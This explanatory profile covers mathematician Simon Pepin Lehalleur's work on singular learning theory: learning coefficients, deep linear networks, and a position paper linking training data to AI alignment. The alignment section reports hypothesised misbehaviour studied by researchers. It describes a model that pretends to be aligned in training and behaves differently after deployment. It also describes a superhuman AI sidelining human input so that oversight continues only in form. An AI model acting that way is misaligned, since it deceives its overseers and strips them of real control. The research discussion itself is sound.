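# Simon Pepin Lehalleur on singular learning theory and how training data shapes AI alignment

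## From algebraic geometry to singular learning theory

Simon Pepin Lehalleur is a mathematician who trained in algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define, and later turned to singular learning theory (SLT). SLT is a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn from data. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it over some 25 years within Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been applying it to AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. In the group's position paper, *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment depends on understanding how training data shapes the inside of a model.

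### From Zurich to Amsterdam

Pepin Lehalleur received a doctorate from the University of Zurich in 2015 with a thesis on motives of commutative group schemes. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Simon Pepin Lehalleur* lists Joseph Ayoub as the adviser. A motive is an object that geometers attach to an algebraic shape to bring together information that many different ways of measuring the shape pick up separately.

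Pepin Lehalleur spent most of the following decade on motives. The early entries in *Research*, a list of publications on Pepin Lehalleur's website, extend the thesis and include a paper of more than 120 pages in *Advances in Mathematics* in 2019. A long series of papers with Victoria Hoskins then works out the motives of moduli spaces, which are spaces in which each point represents a geometric object. Pepin Lehalleur continued to work on pure geometry after starting on machine learning. The latest item in MaRDI's *Simon Pepin Lehalleur*, an entry in a German mathematical database, is a paper on hypersurfaces from March 2024.

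By then Pepin Lehalleur was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam and had already taught SLT there. The University of Amsterdam's *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023) announced an informal workshop for 18 to 21 September 2023, built around a new method for measuring the complexity of trained networks. Pepin Lehalleur was scheduled to give four of the ten talks, covering most of the theory from the definition of a singular model to Watanabe's main results. One discussion topic for the last day was whether SLT offers any insight into "out-of-distribution" generalisation, or how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. The position paper addressed that question seventeen months later.

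Lecture notes followed in April 2024. That spring, during a stay at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, Pepin Lehalleur began collaborating with the geometer Richárd Rimányi. The collaboration led to *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (2024), which gives an exact complexity formula for a simplified kind of neural network. On 22 May 2025, he gave two lectures at King's College London. He ends the abstract, *Singular learning theory and machine learning* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2025), by promising to argue, "time permitting", for an SLT-inspired view of the role of generalisation in AI safety.

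That promise is the closest Pepin Lehalleur's solo work comes to a personal statement on AI risk. It contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and no view on when dangerous systems might arrive. The 2024 lecture notes do not mention safety. The position paper does treat misaligned AI as a serious danger, but it is the joint work of eight authors, who say in a footnote that they presume the reader accepts the problem's importance and will not debate it.

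### Timaeus and Resolution

In late October 2023, a month after the Amsterdam workshop, Timaeus launched as a research organisation to bring "deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences" to alignment. Its first two subjects were SLT and developmental interpretability, which tries to understand a network by tracking how its internal structure forms during training. Jesse Hoogland was executive director, and the core team included two of the Amsterdam speakers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden. Daniel Murfet, then at the University of Melbourne, had set the research agenda.

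Pepin Lehalleur was an outside collaborator of Timaeus. The organisation's launch post listed Pepin Lehalleur, with the Amsterdam postdoc as affiliation, under "Friends and Collaborators", and noted that inclusion did not imply endorsement of its views. The position paper of February 2025 still gives Pepin Lehalleur's affiliation as the Korteweg-de Vries Institute for Mathematics in Amsterdam and acknowledges support from a European Research Council grant, while four of the other seven authors list Timaeus. The link was still close, since Timaeus presented the paper in its review of 2024 as the description of its own research agenda. No public source confirms a later staff post or gives a current affiliation, and the King's College announcement has only empty brackets after Pepin Lehalleur's name.

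Timaeus began with four people and about $145,000, and had eight people and around $2.5 million for 2025. In June 2026 its leaders and researchers joined members of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute to found a larger non-profit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden are among the founders, but Pepin Lehalleur is not on the published list. Resolution then announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on the need for computing power.

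The new organisation is betting on several approaches, including SLT. Its founders expect the theory to help find the "knobs" of training, the moments when an intervention would most affect a model's behaviour, and they look to other research for how to set them. SLT's role is more modest than it was at Timaeus, where it was the main focus. Outside the alignment community, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) counts the SLT programme among the efforts towards "a fundamental mechanics of learning", with tools unlike those of the others.

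### Loss, posterior, and two kinds of model

Pepin Lehalleur's best introduction to that toolkit is a set of notes from April 2024, *Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024). The notes begin with the geometry and reach statistics only about a third of the way in, with the warning "I am not a statistician".

Suppose an unknown process produces data, and a model with parameters *w* assigns a probability to each possible observation. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The loss L(*w*) measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over *n* observed samples, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each. The population loss is the same average taken over the whole data distribution. Subtracting from it the lowest loss any predictor could reach gives the relative entropy K(*w*), which is zero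 exactly when the model matches the true process. For a network that predicts a number, with the usual assumption of Gaussian noise, K is half the mean squared error between the network's function and the true one.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, which gives the probabilities before any data arrive, multiplies it by exp(−nL(*w*)), and rescales so that the total is one, which gives the posterior. Because *n* is in the exponent, small differences in loss soon have large effects. If two settings have equal prior probability but one has a loss higher by 0.01, then after 1,000 samples the worse setting has about 1/22,000 of the other's posterior density. The posterior therefore concentrates around the settings of lowest loss, and how it changes as *n* grows further depends on the shape of the loss there.

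A regular model has a single best setting, and the loss curves upward from it in every direction like the bottom of a bowl. Classical statistics deals with this case. The posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best setting as the number of data points, *n*, grows. The expected generalisation error, the gap between the learner's predictions and the truth on new data, falls as *d*/2*n*, where *d* is the number of parameters, so every extra parameter makes generalisation worse.

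All other models are singular. Any model with a symmetry is singular, and neural networks have many symmetries. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The classical formula fails for singular models, which matters in practice because networks with enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly often predict new data well.

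### The learning coefficient

SLT replaces *d*/2 with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. Two models with one parameter each show how it works. Suppose the data are noisy measurements of a quantity whose true value is zero. One model estimates the value as *w*, and the other as *w*². Up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect λ, the relative entropy is *w*² for the first model and *w*⁴ for the second. Both functions have their only minimum at *w* = 0, but *w*⁴ is much flatter there. Its second derivative is zero at that point, so the second model is singular.

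One way to measure flatness is by the length of the interval of parameters where the loss is below a small threshold ε. The length is 2ε^(1/2) for *w*² and 2ε^(1/4) for *w*⁴. With ε at 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient λ, which is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴.

The same exponents govern the posterior. The weight near the minimum is an integral, and a change of variable gives its dependence on *n*:

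∫ exp(−n*w*²) d*w* = C₁ · n^(−1/2)

∫ exp(−n*w*⁴) d*w* = C₂ · n^(−1/4)

(For the second, substituting *u* = n^(1/4)·*w* leaves an integral over *u* that doesn't involve *n*.) As data accumulate, the weight around the sharper minimum shrinks faster. Taking the negative logarithm turns n^(−λ) into λ log n, plus a constant.

Watanabe proved that this pattern holds far beyond such toy cases. Let U be a small region of parameter space around a best local setting *u*, and let Z(U) be its posterior weight before rescaling. Then, under technical conditions,

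−log Z(U) ≈ nL(*u*) + λ log n.

The first term favors accuracy. The second penalizes complexity and is lower for flatter, more degenerate solutions. If two regions fit the data equally well and have coefficients 1/2 and 1/4, then after a million samples the flatter one has about 32 times the weight of the other, ignoring constant factors. The full formula also contains a correction that grows only as log log n. The proof is difficult because the learner has only the loss on a random sample, not the population loss. Watanabe had to control the fluctuations between the two where the minimum is degenerate.

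The same theorem gives an expected generalisation error of λ/*n*. For a regular model λ equals *d*/2, which recovers the classical result, and for a singular model it is at most *d*/2. So 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters, which is one half for the model with loss *w*⁴. Pepin Lehalleur concludes that in machine learning, adding parameters need not hurt a singular model, since λ may stay low while *d* grows.

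### Why a geometer's tools apply

In the notes, a singularity is a point where a function and all its first derivatives are zero. K is never negative, so every setting where K is zero, which is where the loss is lowest, is a singularity of K. Watanabe's theorem shows that the model's asymptotic performance depends on the most degenerate of these singularities. Geometers had studied λ under the name "real log-canonical threshold" well before anyone used it to understand neural networks.

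They also had a method for computing it. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that, after a suitable change of coordinates, any real-analytic function (one that a convergent power series describes near each point) is locally a product of powers of the coordinates times a factor that is never zero. The integral then splits into one-variable pieces like those above. For example, substituting *w*₁ = *a* and *w*₂ = *ab* turns K = *w*₁² + *w*₂² into *a*²(1 + *b*²), and the change of area contributes a factor |*a*|. The rule is to add one to the exponent of *a* in the area factor and divide by its exponent in the function. This gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is *d*/2 for two parameters, as expected for a regular model.

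By contrast, K = *w*₁²*w*₂² arises when a model multiplies its two weights together and the right answer is zero. The best settings then form a cross, made up of the two lines where one weight or the other is zero, and λ drops to 1/2. The Amsterdam programme listed for discussion the objection that singular points have zero volume and computers work with finite precision, so it is unclear why such points should matter to a real system. They matter because a learner with limited data or limited precision cannot distinguish the optimum from the near-optimal settings around it, and the cross, though it has no area itself, is surrounded by a large area of such settings. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings with *w*₁² + *w*₂² below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.0003, while those with *w*₁²*w*₂² below 0.0001 cover about 0.22, some 700 times as much.

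Complex geometry has a parallel invariant with ties to many parts of the subject, including motivic zeta functions, which are close to Pepin Lehalleur's earlier field. The notes leave open which of these ties carry over to the real numbers and which matter to statistics. Few geometers work in the area so far. One explicit aim of MPI CBG's *Singular Learning Theory Days* (2026), a meeting planned for Dresden in October 2026, is to build "a lasting bridge" to complex and algebraic geometry.

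### From the theorem to a trained network

Networks used in practice do not meet all of the theorem's assumptions. Many use the rectified linear unit, a function with a kink at zero, so their loss is only piecewise analytic. Pepin Lehalleur's advice is to "table the issue", since the theory seems to work well empirically anyway. Watanabe's formulas describe the limit of large *n*. The proofs also yield bounds for every *n*, but Pepin Lehalleur knew of no one who had applied them. The largest gap between theory and practice is that engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. Stochastic gradient descent takes small steps that lower the loss on samples of data, and it visits only a tiny part of parameter space.

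This last point is the reason for a local version of λ. Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei defined an estimator for the local learning coefficient (LLC), the learning coefficient near one particular setting *w*\*, such as the weights of a trained network. A sampling algorithm explores settings around *w*\*, with a penalty on distance to keep it close, and records how far the loss rises on average. Near a flat minimum it rises little. With the sampler's temperature set to log n, the average rise in n times the loss is about λ log n, so dividing by log n gives an estimate of λ. This is justified only at settings where the loss is at its minimum. The estimator also "behaves well" elsewhere, which the notes label a mystery, and as of 2024 it was an open question what it measures geometrically at those points. Studies of networks in the middle of training rely on the estimator at such points.

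The learning coefficient λ also depends on the data distribution, because K compares the model with the process that generated the data. Pepin Lehalleur regards this as a theoretical strength, since it lets the theory explain why one model generalises differently on different data. It is also the mathematical basis for the later argument about alignment. In practice, this dependence is an obstacle, because nobody knows the true distribution behind real data. The exact value of λ is therefore almost never available, and researchers need cases where it is known to check their estimates against. Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, are one such case, thanks to a calculation by Miki Aoyagi that Pepin Lehalleur calls a "tour de force".

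## An exact complexity formula for deep linear networks

Miki Aoyagi's exact formula for λ in deep linear networks is complicated, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi began their joint paper to understand it better. They found that λ has a simple geometric meaning. It is half the number of independent conditions the weights must satisfy for the network to compute the right function.

### Which matrices multiply to B?

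A deep linear network with layers of widths d₀, d₁, …, d_N has one matrix of weights for each step between layers. The matrix A₁ turns an input of d₀ numbers into d₁ numbers, A₂ turns those into d₂ numbers, and so on. Because there are no non-linear functions between these steps, the whole network multiplies its input by a single matrix, the product A_N⋯A₂A₁. Extra layers therefore add no new functions, only many more choices of weights that give the same function.

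Suppose that the data also follow a linear rule, so that each output is a fixed matrix B times the input, plus Gaussian noise. The relative entropy is then, for the purpose of finding λ,

K = ‖A_N⋯A₂A₁ − B‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. Strictly, K is an average over inputs. As Aoyagi shows in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), the average and the sum differ by at most constant factors, which do not affect λ, as long as the inputs vary in every direction. K is zero exactly when the product equals B. Finding the optimal parameters therefore means finding every tuple of matrices, of the prescribed sizes, that multiplies to B.

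The solutions usually form several pieces, called irreducible components. The codimension of a piece is the number of parameters minus its dimension, or roughly the number of independent conditions that define it. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi write C for the codimension of the largest pieces and θ for the number of these pieces. With widths (1,1,1) and B = 0, the network has two weights, a and b, and the condition is ab = 0. The solutions are the two lines of the cross described earlier, so C = 1, θ = 2 and λ = 1/2.

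With widths (2,2,2) and B = 0, there are two 2×2 matrices and eight parameters. Setting either A₁ or A₂ to zero makes the product zero and takes four conditions. Only three are needed if both matrices have rank one. The determinant of A₁ must be zero, which is one condition, and A₂ must send the one-dimensional image of A₁ to zero, which is two. Hence C = 3, θ = 1 and λ = 3/2. A regular model with eight parameters would have λ = 4.

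| Widths (B = 0) | Parameters | Codimensions of the pieces | C | θ | λ | λ of a regular model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1,2,1) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| (1,1,2) | 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| (2,2,2) | 8 | 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 1 | 3/2 | 4 |
| (2,3,2) | 12 | 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (2,2,3) | 10 | 4, 4, 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The second and third rows use the same widths in a different order. For (1,2,1), the condition is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0, which defines one piece. For (1,1,2), it is ab₁ = ab₂ = 0, which holds if a = 0 or b₁ = b₂ = 0 and so defines two pieces of different sizes. The parameter counts also differ, but C and θ agree. They also agree for (2,3,2) and (2,2,3), and the paper proves that reordering any list of widths leaves them unchanged.

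### Counting types of chain

The proof treats each layer as a vector space and each weight matrix as a map from one space to the next. Together, these spaces and maps form a quiver representation, which algebraists have studied since the 1970s. Changing coordinates within the layers changes the matrices but not the structure of the chain, so two weight settings count as the same type if a change of coordinates turns one into the other.

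A theorem of Pierre Gabriel implies that every such chain splits into very simple ones, in which a single number appears at some layer, passes unchanged through the next few, and disappears. The chain can then be drawn as columns of dots, one per layer, with a line through the dots that each number passes. Its type depends only on how many lines run from each column to each other column, so there are finitely many types. For widths (2,2,2), there are ten types. In six of them, no line runs all the way from the first column to the last, so the product of the matrices is zero.

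The codimension of a type is the number of pairs of lines in which the second starts later and ends later than the first, with no empty column between them. In the largest piece for (2,2,2), the four lines occupy column 0, columns 0–1, columns 1–2 and column 2. The pairs that qualify are 0 with 1–2, 0–1 with 1–2, and 0–1 with 2, so the codimension is again 3.

In principle, we can find C by taking the smallest such count among the types with a zero product. But the number of types grows quickly with the size of the network, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give three ways to find C without checking every type.

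### Three forms of the answer

One form is a power series in a variable q. Let P_s stand for 1/((1−q)(1−q²)⋯(1−q^s)), with P₀ = 1. Then, for B = 0,

Σ_s (−1)^s q^(s(s−1)/2) · P_s · P_(d₀−s) · P_(d₁−s) ⋯ P_(d_N−s) = θq^C + higher powers of q,

where s runs from 0 to the smallest width. For (1,1,1) the left side is 1/(1−q)³ − 1/(1−q), which begins with 2q, so θ = 2 and C = 1. The derivation uses equivariant cohomology, a way of attaching algebraic invariants to a space together with its symmetries. Since the widths enter only as factors of a product, their order cannot matter. The authors expect that an elementary proof of this fact exists, but they did not have one. Pairing off the types for one order with the types for another does not work in general, because there may be more of one than of the other.

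Knowing that order is irrelevant, they sort the widths from smallest to largest, d′₀ ≤ d′₁ ≤ … ≤ d′_N, and turn the problem into a small optimisation. In the drawing, d′₀ lines could run the whole way, and each needs one cut. Let e_i be the number of cuts between columns i−1 and i. C is the smallest possible value of

Σ_(j≤i) e_i (e_j + d′_j − d′_(j−1)), where the e_i add up to d′₀,

and θ is the number of choices that reach it. If all layers have the same width d, the sum simplifies to (d² + e₁² + … + e_N²)/2, which is lowest when the cuts are spread as evenly as possible. For (2,2,2), one cut in each matrix costs 3 and two cuts in the same matrix cost 4. The largest family of networks that compute zero is therefore one in which every layer loses a little rank, not one in which a single layer is dead.

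The last form is explicit. Let m be the largest l for which d′₀ + … + d′_l ≥ l·d′_l, let S be the sum d′₀ + … + d′_m, and let f be the fractional part of S/m. Then

C = m·f(1−f)/2 − (m−1)S²/(2m) + Σ_(0≤i<j≤m) d′_i d′_j,

and θ is the number of ways to choose m·f objects out of m. Only the narrowest layers count. With widths (2,*h*,2), for example, C is 4 for every hidden width *h* from 3 upwards, although the parameter count keeps growing.

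For a B of rank r, one subtracts r from every width, computes C as before, and adds r(d₀ + d_N − r). This last term depends on the first and last widths, so for a non-zero B the codimension of the solution set can change with the order of the layers. For example, when r = 1, the codimension is 2 for widths (1,1,2) and 1 for widths (1,2,1).

The 2024 paper described the largest pieces themselves only for widths in increasing or decreasing order. Koncki and Rimányi's *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero* (2025) extends the description to any order. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya's *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification* studies the same solution sets by cutting them into smooth parts according to rank.

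### Half the codimension

Aoyagi's formula for λ also begins by subtracting r from every width. It keeps the ℓ+1 narrowest layers, chosen by a rule like the one for m. Call their reduced widths M₀, …, M_ℓ and their sum S. Let a be the remainder when ℓ divides S, or ℓ itself if there is no remainder. Then

λ = (r(d₀ + d_N) − r²)/2 + a(ℓ−a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − (M₀² + … + M_ℓ²)/4.

Comparing this with the explicit formula for C shows that it is exactly C/2, where C is now the codimension of the set of tuples that multiply to B. The result depends on Aoyagi's calculation of λ, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi contribute the geometry that explains it.

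The paper also translates Aoyagi's formula for the multiplicity, a second number that governs the log log n correction in Watanabe's theorem. Aoyagi's formula is a(ℓ−a) + 1, but the paper omits the 1. Aoyagi's version correctly gives a multiplicity of 2 for ab = 0. The error does not affect λ.

For any analytic loss, λ is at most C/2. At a typical point of the largest piece, K stays at zero along the piece and can rise only in the C remaining directions. If K rises quadratically in all of them, each contributes 1/2 to λ, for a total of C/2. If K is flatter, λ is lower. For example, the one-parameter model with K = *w*⁴ has C = 1 but λ = 1/4. Deep linear networks always have λ = C/2, so all their extra simplicity comes from the size of the solution set, and none from unusual flatness around it. The paper describes them as "mildly singular" in this sense.

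Such networks can still be very far from regular. A network with ten layers of weights, all of width 10, has 1,000 parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 500. When B = 0, the formula gives C = 55 and λ = 27.5. With a hundred layers and 10,000 parameters, λ is still 27.5. The target matters more than the depth here. At either depth, λ is 45 if B has rank 5 and 50 if B has full rank. As long as the inputs vary in every direction, the rank of B is the only feature of the data that affects λ in this model.

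### Checking the estimates

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tests the LLC estimator on deep linear networks of random depth and width, with up to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values, whether the sampler started from a randomly chosen optimum or from one found by stochastic gradient descent.

One weakness of the comparison was that Aoyagi's λ is the lowest value anywhere in the solution set, and a random optimum may have a higher one. In the (2,2,2) case with B = 0, λ is 3/2 when both matrices are zero, but 2 when A₁ is zero and A₂ is invertible, because only the piece A₁ = 0 passes through that point. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expected the local value to be half the codimension of the largest piece through the point, and left the question for later work. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) states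 a version for networks of equal widths and uses it to build a benchmark with exact values of λ at many kinds of optimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland credit Pepin Lehalleur's feedback for the distinction between the most degenerate points and the others.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers, and all five could produce unbiased estimates at some step size. With the standard method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, many runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step to each parameter were more reliable on the larger networks. In a separate comparison on small networks, the standard sampler's estimates were too low at the most degenerate points and accurate elsewhere. The adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at the less degenerate points, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Computing exact values at arbitrary points is feasible only up to about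 10,000 parameters, because the number of optimisation problems to solve grows too fast.

These checks matter because the usual convergence proofs for such samplers do not cover deep linear networks. The proofs assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly, but the loss of a linear network with N layers of weights is a polynomial of degree 2N. Good results here are still weak evidence about networks whose solutions are flatter than quadratic, because a mildly singular model has no such solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland give the same warning and cite the λ = C/2 theorem as the reason.

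### Non-linear networks, saddles and training

Furman and Lau thought that testing the estimator's accuracy on non-linear networks would need substantial new mathematics. Some of that mathematics now exists for small or shallow models. Aoyagi extends the calculations to networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds rather than exact values. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ exactly for any model with two parameters whose K is a polynomial with rational coefficients. No comparable formula covers deep non-linear networks.

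Even for linear networks, the theorem describes only the bottom of the loss landscape, and only when the network can represent B exactly. Training also passes near saddle points, where the loss is level but not at its minimum. *The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks* classifies these, again by the ranks of partial products, and *From Lazy to Rich* solves the training dynamics exactly for certain starting points. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi say their results do not bear directly on either problem, though they hope the quiver approach will help. The LLC estimator does seem to provide some information near saddle points. When Furman and Lau trained a linear network from small initial weights, the network moved from saddle to saddle, gaining rank, and the estimate rose each time the loss fell.

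## The argument that alignment depends on how data shapes structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity as a possible cause of misaligned AI. Their position paper of February 2025 argues from four premises to a conclusion:

1. Alignment methods such as fine-tuning and learning from human feedback work by changing the training distribution.
2. The training distribution shapes a model's internal structure.
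3. Internal structure determines how the model generalises.
4. Two models with equal training loss can have different structures, and so generalise differently.
5. Therefore testing alone cannot assure anyone that a model is safe.

The authors infer that alignment needs a science of the whole chain, from data through structure to behaviour.

### How well the premises hold

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer. Neither method writes a rule into the network. Hoogland (2025) points out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that the same algorithms also produce capabilities. Reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model when it uses an automatic checker for mathematics, and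 a better-behaved assistant when it uses human preferences. The word "data" fits fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning, where a model's own actions help generate what it learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors list this as a further challenge.

The evidence that data shapes structure comes mostly from small models. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Small language models learn pairs of adjacent words, then longer sequences, then more complex patterns such as nested brackets.

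Structure determines generalisation almost by definition, because a network's weights fix its output on every input. The substantive claim is that researchers can describe those weights as algorithms and representations, and learn from the description what tests would miss. SLT does not yet connect structure to generalisation in this way. Its standard result, an error of λ/*n*, covers only new samples from the training distribution. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives a bound for Bayesian learning that also holds outside that distribution.

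The fourth premise is that the training data do not single out one solution, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Hoogland's example is a model that pretends to be aligned, which would behave like an aligned model in training but differently after deployment. Tests still give evidence about inputs similar to those tested, so the conclusion is only that they cannot provide assurance for a widely deployed system that will meet very different inputs.

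### When the simpler solution wins

The authors' more unusual claim is that training could go wrong even with a perfect specification, in which aligned behaviour has the lowest loss of all. They compare two solutions. Solution *v* is accurate, complex and aligned. Solution *u* is simpler, slightly less accurate and misaligned, so L(*u*) is above L(*v*) and λ(*u*) is below λ(*v*). By Watanabe's expansion, the negative logarithm of the posterior weight around each solution is approximately

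nL(*u*) + λ(*u*) log n  and  nL(*v*) + λ(*v*) log n.

The solution with the smaller total has more weight. If the lower-order terms cancel, *u* therefore dominates as long as

n / log n < (λ(*v*) − λ(*u*)) / (L(*u*) − L(*v*)).

The left side grows with n, so *v* wins eventually.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *u* has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while *v* has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 60. The right side is then 50/0.01 = 5,000, and n/log n reaches that value at about 54,500 samples. At 10,000 samples, *v*'s lower loss adds 100 to the log of its weight relative to *u*, but its higher λ subtracts about 460, so *u* has about e³⁶⁰ times the weight of *v*. The switch is abrupt, because *u* still has about 100 times the weight of *v* 500 samples before the crossing, and *v* has about 100 times the weight of *u* 500 samples after it.

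Rare cases take a lot of data to teach, because the loss is an average over all the data. Suppose *u* and *v* differ on only one input in 10,000, where the loss of *u* is higher by 1. The average gap is then 0.0001, and with the same values of λ, *v* outweighs *u* only after about 7.9 million samples. If the two solutions fit the data equally well, more data makes the problem worse, because the ratio of *u*'s weight to *v*'s grows as n⁵⁰.

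### From simplification to misalignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together point to a single way of behaving. A model might instead learn a shortcut that complies with them on most training inputs but misses edge cases and fine moral distinctions. The inequality applies directly to this case.

Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors expect compression to make the problem worse. Engineers prune a network by removing weights, or quantise it by storing the weights less precisely, so that it can run on a phone or a robot. Both methods tend to give up some accuracy for a simpler model. But a smaller file does not necessarily mean a lower λ, and they offer no test of whether compression damages aligned behaviour first.

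Two other cases depend on what the data contain. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors treat it partly as a claim about data: if such strategies are a deep pattern in the world, large networks may find them and encode them robustly. In the "Queen's dilemma", a superhuman AI learns that people are comparatively poor at making decisions. It might then sideline human input without openly contradicting it, so that human oversight continues in form only. The pattern the AI learned would be true, so correcting errors in the training data would not remove it.

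The last case is distribution shift, a change in the inputs between training and deployment. Other researchers have found that a little further training can undo safety fine-tuning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning creates shallow structures, which might break in new conditions while the model's capabilities survive. This concern applies even if training found the aligned solution.

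### Does SGD behave like the posterior?

The inequality describes a Bayesian learner. To apply it to real training, the authors hypothesise that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a given step favours the same solutions as the posterior at some sample size, with this sample size growing as training continues. Murfet, one of the eight authors, said in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview from May 2024, that no rigorous theory justified this hypothesis, although SGD had seemed to follow the posterior in one toy model.

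The position paper's main evidence is an experiment by four of its authors, reported in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 2.65 million parameters each. Every input was a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where x was a list of eight random numbers and y was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights, called a task, stayed the same throughout a sequence, and the network had to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. The researchers drew the tasks from a fixed set of size M, which they varied from 1 to 32,768. They also trained one network on an unlimited supply of tasks.

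A network can solve this problem by memorising the M tasks and working out which one fits the sequence, which gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. It can also use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the task from the pairs alone and so also works on tasks outside the set. As M grows, memorising should become more complex and its advantage in accuracy should shrink. The inequality then predicts that networks will go straight to memorising when M is small, use ridge regression before switching to memorising when M is intermediate, and stay with ridge regression when M is large.

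Training broadly followed this pattern. With M between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network began to memorise. With M at 362 or more, networks reached ridge regression and stayed there. Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) also fitted the pattern. The estimate for memorising networks rose with M, and it passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the value of M where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorising.

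Some results fit the theory less well. The estimated complexity of the memorising solution unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32. Bayesian theory also predicts that this solution should always replace ridge regression eventually, but above the threshold it never did. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the networks lacked capacity or training time, or whether SGD differs from Bayesian inference here. Their trade-off also does not cover "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training data and later moves to a simpler solution that generalises.

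The simpler solution was the one that generalised, which is the most awkward result for the alignment argument. Longer training replaced ridge regression with a method that did better on the training tasks and worse on all others. The bias towards simplicity would have helped a designer who wanted the general rule, and that designer should have stopped training early. The experiment is good evidence that SGD can pass through a simple solution on its way to an accurate one, but it doesn't support the assumption that the simple solution is the dangerous one.

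### High dimensions and finite data

The position paper appears to have no published review or rebuttal, but SLT itself has critics. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the expansion can fail badly for realistic networks, even if they learn in a Bayesian way. Watanabe's theorem fixes the number of parameters and lets n grow without limit. For a network with very many parameters, the n needed to guarantee that the formula is accurate may be exponentially large. Exact singularities are also fragile, because almost any small change to the loss function removes them.

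Deep linear networks show the difficulty. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. λ depends on the target matrix only through its rank, so a singular value of 0.01 counts as much as one of 100. But a learner can distinguish 0.01 from zero only when n is well above 1/0.01² = 10,000. In real networks, the singular values of the weight matrices shrink gradually, roughly as a power law, with no clear gap between large and small. Vaintrob argues that SLT then gets even the leading behaviour wrong, wherever one cuts off the small values.

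A later post, *learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, analyzes a non-linear network with 128 hidden units that learns to output zero. In Vaintrob's experiment, the measured complexity kept growing, roughly as the square of log n. Vaintrob concludes that it would level off at λ only with an astronomically large amount of data. Watanabe and a commenter pointed out that the post's value for λ, 64, was much too high. Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that the limit was still out of reach. The commenter also observed that the argument needs λ to grow with the network's width, and that λ does not do so in a comparable linear network.

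Murfet had already said on AXRP that how far the theory applies is an empirical question. Murfet considered the agreement between toy models and Bayesian theory quite solid, but did not know whether it extended to very large models. Murfet also trusted changes in LLC estimates more than their absolute values. Even in a toy model, the lower-order terms that the inequality ignores were large enough to matter. In the invented example above, a difference of 50 in those terms in favour of *u* would move the crossing from 54,500 samples to about 60,000.

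Vaintrob admires much of Timaeus's experimental work but considers it thermodynamics rather than evidence about singularities. Even if this objection is right, there could still be a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, because thermodynamics has a similar trade-off between energy and entropy, a measure of how many ways a system can be arranged. But the threshold formula would not hold, because it needs a fixed λ for each solution.

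### Is aligned behaviour more complex?

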